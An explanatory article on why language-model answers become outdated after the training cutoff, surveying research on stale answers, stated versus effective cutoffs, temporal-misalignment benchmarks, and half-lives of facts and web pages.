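# Outdated answers from language models when the facts change

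## How an answer goes out of date while the question stays the same

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting which words are likely to follow a given input. Its developer adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to fit a very large collection of documents, then releases the model with the weights fixed. The collection contains nothing from after a date called the training cutoff. Officeholders, laws, prices and medical recommendations change after that date, but a model that answers from its weights alone keeps giving the answers that its training text supported.

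Tom Wolf was governor of Pennsylvania in September 2022, and Josh Shapiro succeeded him in January 2023. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model from Meta with a cutoff of September 2022, answered Wolf when asked who governs the state in 2024. With random sampling switched off, the same weights give the same answer to the same question every time. That answer became false on the day Shapiro took office, although the model had not changed. A reader can't tell from the reply that it is out of date, because the wording is as fluent as it was when Wolf was governor.

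### Facts with dates

Elbadry and colleagues treat a fact as a function of time. A fact φ pairs an entity with a relation, such as Pennsylvania with "head of government". Its history is a series of intervals that do not overlap, each with one holder, and the correct answer at time t, written a\*(φ, t), is whoever holds the position in the interval that contains t. If τ is a model's cutoff, the fact has drifted for that model when

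a\*(φ, τ) ≠ a\*(φ, now).

Whether a fact has drifted therefore depends on the model. The governorship of Pennsylvania has drifted for a model with a cutoff in 2022, but not for one whose training text runs to 2024. The definition also compares only two dates. If a price rises after the cutoff and later returns to its old level, it has not drifted, although the model's answer was wrong while the price was higher. A question is mutable if its correct answer can change over time and evergreen if it can't, as with the year in which a past war ended.

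Wolf is a stale answer because it was once correct but a newer answer has replaced it. Llama-2-7B-Chat made a different kind of mistake, a confabulation, when Elbadry and colleagues asked who coaches the Croatian football club NK Lokomotiva in 2026. It answered Bilić. The coach was Jelavić, and Bilić appears nowhere in the recorded list of the club's coaches, so the answer was not correct at any date. When asked who owned the computer maker Dynabook in 2020, the model answered Toshiba. Toshiba was a past owner, but Sharp owned the company by 2020, two years before the model's cutoff. Elbadry and colleagues label this error an anachronism, because the model gave a past answer even though its training period covered the newer one. A likely reason for such errors is that older documents on a subject outnumber newer ones in the training text.

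The three errors look alike, and Elbadry and colleagues point out that existing detection methods classify them all as factual fabrication, but they need different remedies. A newer document corrects the answer about Pennsylvania. A later training cutoff does not by itself correct the answer about Dynabook, because the right text was already available to the model. The answer naming an invented football coach was never true, so the cause must lie in how the model fills gaps.

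Some outdated answers have more than one cause. When asked who coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, the same model answered Thomas Tuchel, but the correct answer was Luis Enrique. The club had changed coaches after the cutoff, so the fact had drifted. But Tuchel had left in December 2020, so the answer was already out of date at the cutoff, even by the model's own training text. It is still a stale answer because it was once correct.

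### Stored knowledge, retrieved documents and two kinds of shift

A model can also draw its answer from sources outside its weights. In retrieval, a system fetches documents when a user asks a question and gives them to the model with the question. The weights don't change, but a page published that morning can supply the name they lack. Developers document the model's knowledge cutoff and its access to search separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the reference page for a model of that name, states a knowledge cutoff and lists web search among the tools the model can use. Whether a user reads Wolf or Shapiro may therefore depend on whether the system ran a search.

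Nothing in many questions suggests that a search would help. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) indirectly prompted Llama 3.1 70B-Instruct on whether blood lead levels of 15 µg/dL in manufacturing workers require intervention. The model relied on outdated US workplace standards with higher thresholds, and expressed no doubt about how current they were. The European Union had made 15 µg/dL its biological limit in February 2024, after the model's stated cutoff of December 2023. The question doesn't mention time, and Pęzik and colleagues warn that even models with search may fail to recognise such questions as time-sensitive, or may get incomplete results.

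Temporal misalignment is a gap in time between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. It can do harm in two ways, which statisticians call covariate shift and concept shift. If x is a question and y is its correct answer, the data a system receives in use follow a joint distribution, P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x). In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) does not. For example, an assistant receives many more questions about deductions before a tax deadline, though the deductions are the same as the month before. Its overall accuracy may fall if it is weak on tax, but no individual answer has gone from right to wrong. In concept shift, P(y | x) changes, whether or not P(x) does. For example, Pennsylvania gets a new governor, but users ask who governs the state as often and in the same words as before. Stale answers come from concept shift, so someone who monitors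 only the questions, and would notice the increase in tax questions, cannot detect them.

### Stated and effective cutoffs

This assumes that somebody knows the model's cutoff. Developers usually state one, but it often differs from the effective cutoff, the date up to which the model can be shown to know events. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the distinction with the example of a layperson who asks a model for tax advice. The model is advertised as current to 2023, but its version of the tax code dates from 2022.

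Cheng and colleagues estimated each model's effective cutoff by measuring its perplexity on monthly versions of 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so the month with the lowest perplexity is the one whose wording the model has learned best. For models trained on the Pile, an open collection that includes a Wikipedia copy from March 2020, the minimum fell in March 2020, as expected. For the RedPajama models it fell in 2019, although their developers had included a complete Wikipedia copy from March 2023. Cheng and colleagues found two reasons in the training data. Fresh crawls of the web contain a lot of old text, including copies of old Wikipedia pages on other sites. Filters meant to remove duplicates also miss near-copies, so several slightly different old versions remain alongside one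 new one.

This method needs the probabilities that a model assigns to words, which the developers of closed models do not generally release. Pęzik and colleagues need only the answers. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, grouped them by story, and had a language model draft about 8,400 questions. They then selected by hand 1,713 that nobody could have answered reliably before the event, about seven for each week. This rule allows a question about who was shot dead outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024, but excludes one about the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021. Each model under test receives all the questions, with an instruction to write "I don't know" if it does not have the answer. A second model, DeepSeek-V3, scores each answer from 0 (no overlap with the reference answer) to 2 (full agreement). On a sample of 500 questions, its scores agreed well with those of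 two human annotators. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.81 and 0.83.

The scores, ordered by event date, should drop where the training data end. An algorithm called PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time) looks for this drop. It splits the ordered scores into segments, each with its own mean, and chooses the splits that minimize the total misfit within segments plus a penalty for each split. The penalty keeps it from treating each week of low scores as a boundary, and the number of boundaries doesn't have to be set in advance.

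xAI's Grok-4 shows one clear break. Its mean score stays near 1.7 from 2021 until late 2024, then falls within weeks, while the share of questions it declines rises from 6.5% to 77%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 shows two breaks. Its mean score is 1.25 up to February 2023, with 28.7% of questions declined; 0.93 from then to December 2024, with 46.8% declined; and 0.05 afterwards, with 95.1% declined. The second break is close to the model's stated cutoff of January 2025, but the model already declines almost half of the questions from the nearly two years before that break. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that partial cutoffs like the one in February 2023 may reflect stages of training, with a main run on text up to early 2023 and then an update on a smaller selection of newer material.

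Their own results give some reason for caution about that explanation. At least eleven models from nine developers, including Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, have their first break on 19 or 26 February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have ended their main training data in the same fortnight. Web data that many developers share, or a change in the mix of questions, would explain the coincidence more easily. Harder questions alone cannot fully explain it, though, because Grok-4 shows no drop that month.

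The dates below come from the comparison by Pęzik and colleagues. If a model has two breaks, the gap is the time between the stated cutoff and the later break.

| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Model's own answer when asked | Measured break or breaks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 | none |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 | 1 month earlier |
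| Grok-4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 | 2 months later |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 | 3 months earlier |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 | 7 months earlier |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | September 2021 | September 2021, April 2022 | 7 months later |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | 10 months earlier |

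Asking a model when its knowledge ends is the least reliable way to find out. GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model, gave a date two years before its measured break. It also declined only 32% of the questions about later events, so a user who asks about them will often get an attempt at an answer. The break can also vary with model size. Google states the same cutoff for the 27-billion-parameter and 4-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, but the smaller version's only break is in January 2024, four months before the later of the larger version's two breaks.

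Measured cutoff dates can also be wrong. A developer can train a model to decline questions about anything after a certain date, and its scores will then drop at that date even if the weights contain later material. Pęzik and colleagues count refusals separately for this reason, but the count doesn't show what the model might have answered. Lucky guesses and scoring errors have the opposite effect, raising scores after the cutoff. In one model that Pęzik and colleagues checked by hand, 20 of 252 answers about events after the cutoff received full marks, too few to hide the drop.

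A model can also know about events after its stated cutoff date, as GPT-3.5 Turbo does in the table. This worries people who test models as forecasters, since a model that has already read about an event is not predicting it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) reports that this knowledge can extend up to a few months past the cutoff. It recommends using the release date as the strict upper limit, provided that the developer does not add newer facts to the instructions included in every conversation.

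### The age of a new model's knowledge

Anthropic publishes two cutoff dates for some of its models. A spring 2026 edition of its *Models overview* defines the training data cutoff as the broader range of the data, and the reliable knowledge cutoff as the date through which knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the training data cutoff was July 2025 and the reliable knowledge cutoff was January 2025. Publishing both dates goes some way towards stating an effective cutoff, though the developer still sets it.

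For Claude Opus 5, both dates are May 2026, according to Anthropic's reference page for the model, *Claude Opus 5*. The autumn edition of Anthropic's *Models overview* gives a single date, June 2026, for Claude Fable 5.2, which the company released in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). OpenAI's page gives GPT-6 Astra's cutoff as 30 April 2026, and the model catalogue LLM Reference dates the model's announcement to 3 September. The ages below count from the last day of the stated month.

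| Model | Stated cutoff | Release | Age at release | Age one year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | 24 July 2026 | just under 2 months | just under 14 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 4 months | 16 months |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | June 2026 | 9 November 2026 | over 4 months | over 16 months |

These gaps are short by past standards. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was ten months behind at release. But the time between cutoff and release is now the smaller part of the problem, because a model's knowledge keeps ageing while people use it. Anthropic has committed not to retire Claude Opus 5 before 24 July 2027, when its knowledge will be almost 14 months old even if the stated cutoff date is exact. Releasing a newer model does not update products that still use the older one. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, according to the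 Romanian news report *OpenAI a lansat GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026), but it also lets developers lock in a specific version of a model to keep its behaviour consistent, and a locked version keeps its cutoff. In mid-2026, Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* still listed Claude Opus 3, with training data up to August 2023.

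## Testing models on years after their training data

A model's cutoff date shows how old its knowledge is. To measure how much worse the model performs because of its age, researchers train copies of it on text from different periods and test them all on text from the same period. Early experiments used small models, mostly to sort texts into categories. Scores fell as the gap between the training and test periods grew, but much of the drop had a different cause from the outdated answer about Pennsylvania's governor.

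### Eight tasks from four kinds of text

Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, fine-tuned copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by training each copy further on labelled examples of one task. Each copy saw examples from a single period, and within a task every period supplied about the same number. The eight tasks used tweets, scientific papers, news articles and restaurant reviews. The tasks included telling from a single tweet whether the US politician who wrote it was a Democrat or a Republican, identifying the publisher of a news article, summarising an article, and predicting the star rating of a Yelp review.

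To reduce each task to one number, let S(t′ → t) be the score of a model trained on period t′ and tested on period t. Luu and colleagues compare it with the score of a model trained on the test period itself:

D(t′ → t) = −(S(t′ → t) − S(t → t)) × sign(t′ − t).

If scores fall whether the training data is older or newer than the test data, D is negative for older training data and positive for newer, so the points lie along a rising line. The slope of the best-fitting line is the yearly loss for that test period, and the average of these slopes over all test periods is the task's temporal degradation score.

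The party task, for example, is measured by F1 score, which combines the share of a model's picks that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and has a maximum of 100. On tweets from 2020, a model trained on 2020 scored 78.0 and a model trained on 2015 scored 48.4, a loss of 29.6 points over five years, or 5.9 a year. On tweets from 2015, a model trained on 2015 scored 91.4 and a model trained on 2020 scored 45.8, a loss of 9.1 points a year. With the years in between included, the task's degradation score is 7.72 points a year.

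The other tasks lost less, with scores of 5.46 for identifying publishers, 0.98 for recognising how a news article frames its subject, 0.96 for classifying names in tweets and 0.26 for Yelp ratings. The party task degraded eight times as fast as the name task, although both use tweets, so the kind of text alone does not determine the rate. Summaries lost 1.38 points of Rouge-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference summary. That loss is larger than the gap between the three best summarisation systems of the time, which scored within one point of each other.

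Labelled examples from a new year cost much more than raw text, so Luu and colleagues tested whether continued pretraining on unlabelled text could make up for old labels. The table gives scores on the latest period of each task. "Old" means the earliest period, and "new" means the same period as the test.

| Task | Old labels | Old labels, plus old text | Old labels, plus new text | New labels |
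|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party of a tweet's author | 48.4 | 47.5 | 50.8 | 78.0 |
| Type of a name in a tweet | 68.9 | 69.6 | 68.9 | 74.6 |
| Type of a scientific term | 57.2 | 66.4 | 66.8 | 72.5 |
| Conference of an AI paper | 72.0 | 68.8 | 86.0 | 85.0 |
| Publisher of a news article | 52.4 | 54.0 | 53.5 | 88.2 |
| Frame of a news article | 26.0 | 31.8 | 30.0 | 33.4 |
| News summary (Rouge-L) | 29.0 | 29.1 | 28.9 | 31.8 |
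| Yelp rating | 58.3 | 60.1 | 62.3 | 58.3 |

In the party task, new text recovered 2.4 of the 29.6 missing points. For scientific terms it added 9.6 points, but text from 1980–1999 added 9.2, so nearly all of the gain came from training on more scientific text, whatever its date. In six of the eight tasks, scores with new text and old text differed by about two points or less. The conference task is the exception, since new text alone raised the model's score to match that of a model trained on new labels. But the same text lowered the score of the model that already had new labels from 85.0 to 79.4, which suggests that results on this task are unstable.

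### Years and months in the weights

Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023), in *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, repeated the yearly comparison with T5, a Google model family, in sizes of up to three billion parameters. Performance at predicting news text, summarising news and classifying tweets by political party fell almost linearly as the gap between training and test years grew, so the drop over four years was roughly twice the drop over two.

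Nylund and colleagues trained a separate copy of the smallest T5 model on each of 58 months of news from 2012 to 2016, then tested every copy on every month. Each did best on its own month, but also did better on the same calendar month in other years than the distance in time would suggest, probably because elections, holidays and sports seasons recur.

They also looked for time in the weights themselves. If θ_pre stands for the weights of the original model and θ_t for its weights after fine-tuning on period t, the time vector is

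τ_t = θ_t − θ_pre.

A time vector is the change in each of a model's weights after training on data from one period. Vectors from neighbouring years pointed in similar directions, and the less similar two years' vectors were, the worse a model trained on one year did on the other. The correlation between similarity and relative score was 0.63 to 0.67 for the two labelled tasks.

Averaging two time vectors produces a model for the years between them without further training. On the party task, models trained only on 2015 or only on 2020 averaged F1 scores of 0.69 and 0.70 on the years in between. The model made by averaging their vectors scored 0.78, and models trained on the same years they were tested on scored 0.83.

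To reach a later year k from an earlier year j, Nylund and colleagues added the difference between two models trained only on unlabelled text:

τ_k ≈ α₁τ_j + (α₂τ_k^LM − α₃τ_j^LM).

Here τ_j comes from labelled examples from the old year, the vectors marked LM come from raw text, and the α's are multipliers. The gain over the old model grew with the gap between the old year and the target year, though the smallest T5 did not improve on the party task. It is less clear that the raw text caused the gain. Nylund and colleagues tried many combinations of multipliers and reported the best result for each target year, and picking the best requires labelled examples from that year. Enlarging the old task vector, without using any newer text, also improved scores on later years.

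### New topics and changed answers

A classifier can fail on a tweet from 2020 even if nothing it learned has since become false. Luu and colleagues left out every politician who changed parties, so each author's correct label stayed the same, but the tweets had new subjects and new words. This change in the inputs is called covariate shift, and it probably accounts for much of the drop in performance in these studies.

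Some of the evidence comes from vocabulary. Luu and colleagues compared the 10,000 most frequent words of each period, which they describe as a way to measure covariate shift without a model. The more words the training and test periods shared, the better the models scored. The correlation was 0.84 for the party task and at least 0.51 for every other task except Yelp ratings, where it was 0.14. The language of Yelp reviews hardly changed, and the models' scores hardly fell. The monthly pattern supports the same conclusion, because topics recur every January while changes such as a governor leaving office are not seasonal.

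Some of the loss must come from concept shift, where the same words call for a different label. A tweet attacking the president was more likely to come from a Republican in 2015, under Barack Obama, and from a Democrat in 2020, under Donald Trump. The balance of the data also changed. In 2015 it had more than two Republican tweets for each Democratic one, and by 2020 that ratio had reversed. A model trained on 2015 tweets scored 48.4 on tweets from 2020, about the same as random guessing, and unfamiliar words alone may not explain such a large drop. Luu and colleagues did not try to separate the two kinds of shift, which they consider difficult to do.

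The loss of 7.72 points a year and the near-linear decline therefore combine the effect of expired answers with other effects. A developer can't use either figure to estimate what share of a model's stored facts will expire in a year. To isolate expired answers, an experiment has to keep the question fixed and change only the date.

### The same question on different dates

Zhu, Liao and colleagues (2025) built such a test, *EvolveBench*, from 132 subjects in four groups: countries, companies, athletes, and organisations such as universities. The full set has 1,640 queries, and they ran it on 15 models. To test basic recall, they told the model what "today's date" was and asked who currently held a position. They kept the wording the same and varied the date across the subject's history. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 72.0% correctly, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B 67.3% and Llama 2 7B 39.6%.

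The errors fall into two groups of similar size. For GPT-4o, 14.4% of all answers named somebody in the subject's record but for the wrong date, and 13.6% were not in the record. Only the first group can contain outdated answers, and some of its answers may not be outdated, since a model can also name a later holder too early.

Zhu and colleagues also asked about 1 January 2025, at least a year after the stated cutoffs of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. GPT-4o scored 70.5% on those questions and Llama 3.1 70B scored 68.5%, almost the same as on random past dates, so in this sample a year of ageing added few errors. Scores varied far more by subject, averaging about 80 for heads of state, 56 for companies, 43 for athletes and 26 for organisations. Zhu and colleagues suggest that public sources contain fewer dated details about the lower-scoring groups. Some models also failed to account for the date.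 When the stated date was in 2050 and the instructions allowed "Unknown" as an answer, GPT-4o gave that answer 99% of the time and Llama 3 8B only 2%.

*Question Answering under Temporal Conflict* (Özer and Yıldız, 2025) asks models questions that name a year, such as "What team did LeBron James play for in 2014?" Its dataset, Temporal Wiki, pairs these questions with yearly versions of Wikipedia pages. When given no documents, Llama 3.1 70B answered 62% correctly, Llama 3 8B 43% and Mistral 7B 36%. Accuracy tended to be higher for facts that had changed more often, perhaps because frequently edited pages appear more often in training text. However, the correct answer to a question about 2014 doesn't change, so these scores measure how well a model matches facts to years rather than how many of its answers are outdated.

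When given the whole of the latest Wikipedia page, Llama 3.1 70B corrected 62% of the answers it had got wrong alone, but gave wrong answers to 24% of the questions it had got right. These rates imply an overall accuracy of about 71%, up from 62%. Özer and Yıldız then had the model turn each page into dated entries and answer only from the matching ones, which implies an accuracy of about 87%. They also built Unified Clark, a test that joins all the news articles about a subject into one document and asks for every answer over time, such as all of a player's teams. On that test the same model scored 43% with the full text, 68% with retrieved passages and 76% with dated entries. Zhu and colleagues also found that supplying text from the wrong date lowered scores. GPT-4o's score fell from 72.0% to 57.3% with text from after the date in question, and from 70.5% to 61.8% with text from before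 it.

### Old answers from models that have read the new one

Most users don't state a date in their questions. In *When Facts Change*, Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2025) present a test called evolveQA, with 922 questions based on dated announcements by the cloud services AWS and Azure and on the World Health Organization's reports on disease outbreaks. For each of 12 models, they set the correct answers as of that model's training cutoff. An old answer is therefore what Elbadry and colleagues call an anachronism, because the training period covered the newer answer. The test does not measure how models handle changes after the cutoff.

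Questions about unchanging facts from the same sources serve as a control. When models answered in their own words, their accuracy on changing facts was 6 to 26 percentage points below the control for AWS, 8 to 31 points below for the WHO reports and up to 27 points below for Azure. GPT-5-mini, for example, scored 29.6% on changing AWS facts and 55.4% on static ones. Because the two sets contain different questions, part of the gap may reflect differences in difficulty. The share of outdated answers, which ranged from 23% to 54%, is more direct evidence, though it includes some answers that a newer announcement had extended rather than replaced.

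Models that gave an outdated answer had often stored the newer fact. Nakshatri and colleagues took questions that had drawn an outdated answer and asked them again as multiple choice. On average, the models then picked the current answer in 45% of the AWS cases, 41% of the Azure cases and 32% of the WHO cases, although some of these were guesses. Naming the exact product and property being asked about helped by up to 11%, while stating the current date generally did not help.

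In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) tested much newer models on a single legal change. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34, abolished all 696 districts and replaced 10,035 local units with 3,321. Official tables give the old and new answer for every place, and the units the reform did not change serve as a control. Phan and Nguyen asked 67 models which province an old address belongs to, first with no added context, then with a date after the reform, and then with the reform named.

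At least 20 models showed knowledge of the reform by giving only the new province for at least half of the affected addresses when the question mentioned the reform. Of these 20, 14 gave only the new province for at most 11% of the plain questions, and adding a date raised the figure to as much as 100%. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the better models, answered 41 of 80 plain questions correctly. These addresses include the old province's name, which may lead a model to repeat it, so Phan and Nguyen also tested 80 addresses without the province. On these, 10 of 12 models still named only the old province in 68% to 100% of cases when step-by-step reasoning was off and the system prompt (the developer's instructions that precede a conversation) gave today's date. When reasoning was on and the question itself gave the date, seven of eight models never named only the old province. Each figure comes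 from a single run, and Phan and Nguyen chose the date-placement tests after seeing earlier results.

Nakshatri and colleagues, by contrast, found that a date rarely helps. The position of the date and the type of change may partly explain the difference, since the reform took effect for the whole country on one day. Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar, in a separate work with the same main title, *When Facts Change*, studied facts that had changed since the models' cutoffs. According to Phan and Nguyen, stating the date and the cutoff brought mostly small gains there. A date can help a model choose between two answers it learned in training, but it cannot supply an answer that was missing from the training data.

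Phan and Nguyen put all 7,995 questions of their full benchmark, without supporting documents, to seven small models that had not absorbed the reform. The models answered between 32% and 35% of the questions correctly and gave the outdated answer to between 49% and 53%. Five models that had absorbed the reform gave outdated answers between 8% and 47% of the time. All the questions were built around a reform that changed almost every address in the country on one day, so these rates do not apply to an ordinary year.

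## How long facts stay true

Most facts expire one at a time and on unrelated dates, unlike the addresses in Vietnam's reform, which changed all at once. To estimate how many of a model's answers are out of date after a year or two, researchers can use survival analysis, which medical statisticians use to study how long patients live. Applied to facts, it measures how long an answer stays correct before a newer one replaces it.

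### Survival curves and the half-life formula

A survival curve, S(t), gives the share of a group of facts that are still current t years after the clock starts. The hazard is the rate at which the surviving facts expire at a given age. If the hazard has the same value λ at every age, then S(t) = e^(−λt). The half-life h is the time at which half of the group has expired, so λ = ln 2 / h, and the curve becomes

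S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

With a half-life of four years, 84% of the facts are still current after one year, 50% after four and 25% after eight. A constant hazard also means that a fact that has held for ten years is as likely to expire next month as one that became true yesterday. This makes it easier to apply the half-life to a language model, counting from its training cutoff, because the facts it has learned are already of many different ages by then.

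The half-life is ln 2, or about 0.69, of the average lifetime, 1/λ. It is shorter because a few long-lived facts raise the average. *HALO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the half-life formula to filter old facts out of databases of dated political events, but it sets the half-life to 0.5 of the average interval between updates, so facts expire sooner than a constant hazard would imply. Its software made the best predictions with half-lives of about 80 days on one dataset and 160 days on another, though the facts themselves may last longer or shorter.

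Researchers can rarely watch every fact until it expires. If a fact was added a year ago and is still true, it has lasted at least a year, but its full lifespan is unknown. Statisticians call such a record censored. The Kaplan–Meier method includes it for as long as it was observed. To estimate the share of facts still current, the method takes each age at which facts expire, finds the fraction of facts under observation that survived it, and multiplies these fractions together. Suppose that one of ten facts expires after a year, four others were added too recently to be observed for two years, and one of the remaining five expires after two years. The method estimates that 9/10 × 4/5, or 72%, are still current after two years, while simply counting two expirations in ten would give 80%.

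Survival analysis normally treats a fact's first change as the end of its life, even if the fact later returns to its old value and so has not drifted.

### Changes that follow a calendar

The half-life formula fails for facts that change on fixed dates. Governors rarely leave office mid-term, so the chance of a change is close to zero for most of four years and then jumps on inauguration day. Llama-2-7B-Chat named Tom Wolf as governor. A half-life of four years would give that answer a 94% chance of staying correct for the first four months after the model's cutoff, although Wolf was at the end of his second and final term.

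For facts that change yearly, such as tax thresholds and annual product releases, the date of the next change is more useful than a rate. If a tax authority sets new figures every 1 January, a model with a December cutoff is out of date within weeks, but one with a January cutoff stays current for almost a year. Across many models with cutoffs spread evenly over the year, the share with outdated figures rises in a straight line with time since cutoff, to 50% after six months and 100% after twelve. A half-life of six months also gives 50% after six months, but only 75% after twelve. No smooth curve is right for a single model, because all its figures expire on the same day.

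Many facts fall between these extremes. Shrinivasan and Razniewski (2022), in *How Stable is Knowledge Base Knowledge?*, measured the intervals between changes in Wikidata, a free database of structured facts that volunteers maintain. The figure for a country's life expectancy changes once a year and the figure for a company's net profit once a quarter, even though both quantities change all the time. Footballers change teams less regularly. They tend to move every year early in their careers and every three or four years later on, so the chance of a move depends on the player's age as well as on the time since the last move.

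### Edits to databases, articles and web pages

Wikidata keeps its full edit history, so edits are easy to count, but most of them don't record a change in the world. Shrinivasan and Razniewski found 4,429 changes during 2020 in the entries of 2,533 Premier League footballers. They took 50 changes from each of four properties and looked up the reason for each by hand.

| Property | Change in the world | Late addition of an older fact | Correction |
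|---|---|---|---|
| Team | 17% | 47% | 35% |
| Award | 15% | 58% | 26% |
| Event taken part in | 2% | 67% | 31% |
| Country represented | 0% | 76% | 24% |
| All four | 9% | 62% | 29% |

Treating every edit in this sample as a new fact would overstate the rate of change about elevenfold. Shrinivasan and Razniewski also labelled footballers' properties by hand as changeable or stable, and a rule based on past edits found none of the changeable ones. A rule based on how many values a property holds found all of them, since a player with six teams in the record must have moved. The best sign of a real change was an explicit start date within the period. That test found 87% of the real changes, and 83% of the changes it picked out were real.

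Text is harder to track than database entries. Karhade (2026), in *Not All Memories Age the Same*, took 50 revisions from the history of each of 107 Wikipedia articles and extracted 11,157 items from them. The items were categories, lead sentences, summaries of sections and fields from infoboxes, the panels of basic data beside an article. Software turned each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the item expired when a later version's embedding was more than a set distance away. The median shelf life was 3,740 days for infobox fields, 93 days for sections and 46 days for lead sentences. (A table in the same work gives 3,650 and 43 days for the infobox fields and lead sentences.)

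None of these numbers is the half-life of a fact. The 46-day figure is probably much too short, because an editor who rewrites a lead sentence for style may move its embedding past the threshold while every statement in it stays true. The infobox median may also be too short, because only about 40% of infobox fields ever changed. The categories never changed, so their reported median life of 7,358 days can only reflect the length of the record. The length of the record probably has a large effect on the infobox median too, and half of those fields may last well beyond ten years.

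Karhade also tested whether the hazard is constant, by fitting the Weibull curve,

S(t) = e^(−(t/τ)^κ).

Here τ sets the time scale and κ the shape. If κ is 1, this is the half-life formula. The hazard rises with age if κ is above 1 and falls if κ is below 1. In all six groups of Wikipedia items with enough changes to fit, κ was between 0.17 and 0.35. For the group made up mainly of lead sentences, κ was 0.353 and τ was 181 days, which implies a median of 64 days. On the fitted curve, 28% of new sentences last a year, compared with 2% under the half-life formula with the same median. On the fitted curve, a sentence that has lasted two years has a 78% chance of lasting a third.

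A group's hazard can fall with age even if no single item becomes safer, because the items that change quickly expire first and leave the slower ones behind. Karhade suggests a similar selection effect for the most volatile text, where versions that survive many edits are those that editors have repeatedly accepted. In patient records from a simulator called Synthea, the same method showed a rising hazard for one group, chemotherapy drugs. This is another calendar effect, since chemotherapy follows fixed schedules, but the simulator's designers built it in.

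### Half-lives for five classes of web question

A semantic cache stores an assistant's answers and reuses them for similar questions, so its operator has to decide how old a stored answer may be. To inform that decision, Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon (2026) estimated half-lives in *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*. They sorted 8,072 questions into five classes, searched the web for each question, and downloaded the top pages. They downloaded the pages again after about one hour, 12 hours, 24 hours and seven days, and counted a page as changed if its hash, a short code computed from its main text, was different.

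| Class of question | Typical subjects | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Timeless | history, definitions | 22 days |
| Slow | companies, policies | 16 days |
| Medium | finance, news | 15 hours |
| Fast | live scores, prices | 3 hours |
| Real-time | traffic, weather | 30 seconds (assumed) |

The 22-day half-life for timeless questions, such as definitions, measures how long the source pages stay unchanged, not how long the answers stay correct. Even a new banner or a rewritten paragraph changes a page's hash. Mansoor and colleagues had a small language model judge 396 pairs of a question and a changed page, and it found that 34.3% of the changes would make a stored answer wrong. In a separate test on 250 questions, they compared answers generated from the old and new pages, and only 17.2% of page changes led to an error. If these shares applied equally to every class, the half-life for timeless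 questions would rise from 22 days to 64 or 128. Both are still far too short for a question about history, so either the share must be much lower for that class or some of its questions are not timeless.

The fits also depend on which pages a program can open. Many of the most volatile pages, such as live scoreboards, rejected the researchers' automated requests with error 403 ("forbidden"), so they produced no record of change at short intervals. In an earlier fit, this made the fast class look more stable than the medium one. Adding the seven-day downloads put the classes in the expected order, but pages that block scrapers are still missing from the data, so the true half-life of the fast class may be shorter than three hours. For real-time questions, the problem was so severe that Mansoor and colleagues kept their initial assumption of 30 seconds.

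A single half-life could not describe all the pages together either. The number of changed pages was 477 after one hour, 699 after a day and 1,195 after a week. If each page had the same constant chance of changing per hour, and that chance fitted the first two counts, the total would barely have risen after the first day, but it rose by another 496. Mansoor and colleagues ran into this problem when they fitted half-lives to the first hour alone and used them to run the cache at 24 hours. The cache then served outdated material in 3.3% of cases, compared with 1.4% when they fitted and tested on the same data. They attribute the difference to a mixture of rapid minor edits and slower lasting change. The 22-day figure is an extrapolation to three times the longest interval they observed.

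### Reviews and guidelines in medicine

Medical researchers have studied how long published conclusions last, and the events they count are closer to a change in the correct answer. A systematic review gathers all the studies on a clinical question, often to pool their results. In *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (2007), Shojania and colleagues followed 100 reviews of drugs, devices or procedures from 1995 to 2005, until new evidence was important enough to warrant an update. The median survival was 5.5 years, and 23% of the reviews needed an update within two years. The half-life formula with h = 5.5 gives 22%, so a constant hazard fits well. The pace varies by field, and *Systematic online living evidence summaries* cites a median of just under three years where researchers publish a lot.

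Clinical guidelines seem to age differently. *Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality clinical practice guidelines* assessed 17 guidelines from a US government agency. Seven needed a major update, six needed a minor one, three were still valid, and the assessors reached no conclusion on the last. About half were out of date after 5.8 years, which is close to the figure for reviews, but 90% were still valid after 3.6 years, when the half-life formula would give 65%. The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 3.6 years runs from 2.6 to 4.6, but even at 2.6 years the formula gives only 73%. A valid guideline's risk of going out of date must therefore have been low at first and then risen, which supports the assessors' advice to check guidelines every three years.

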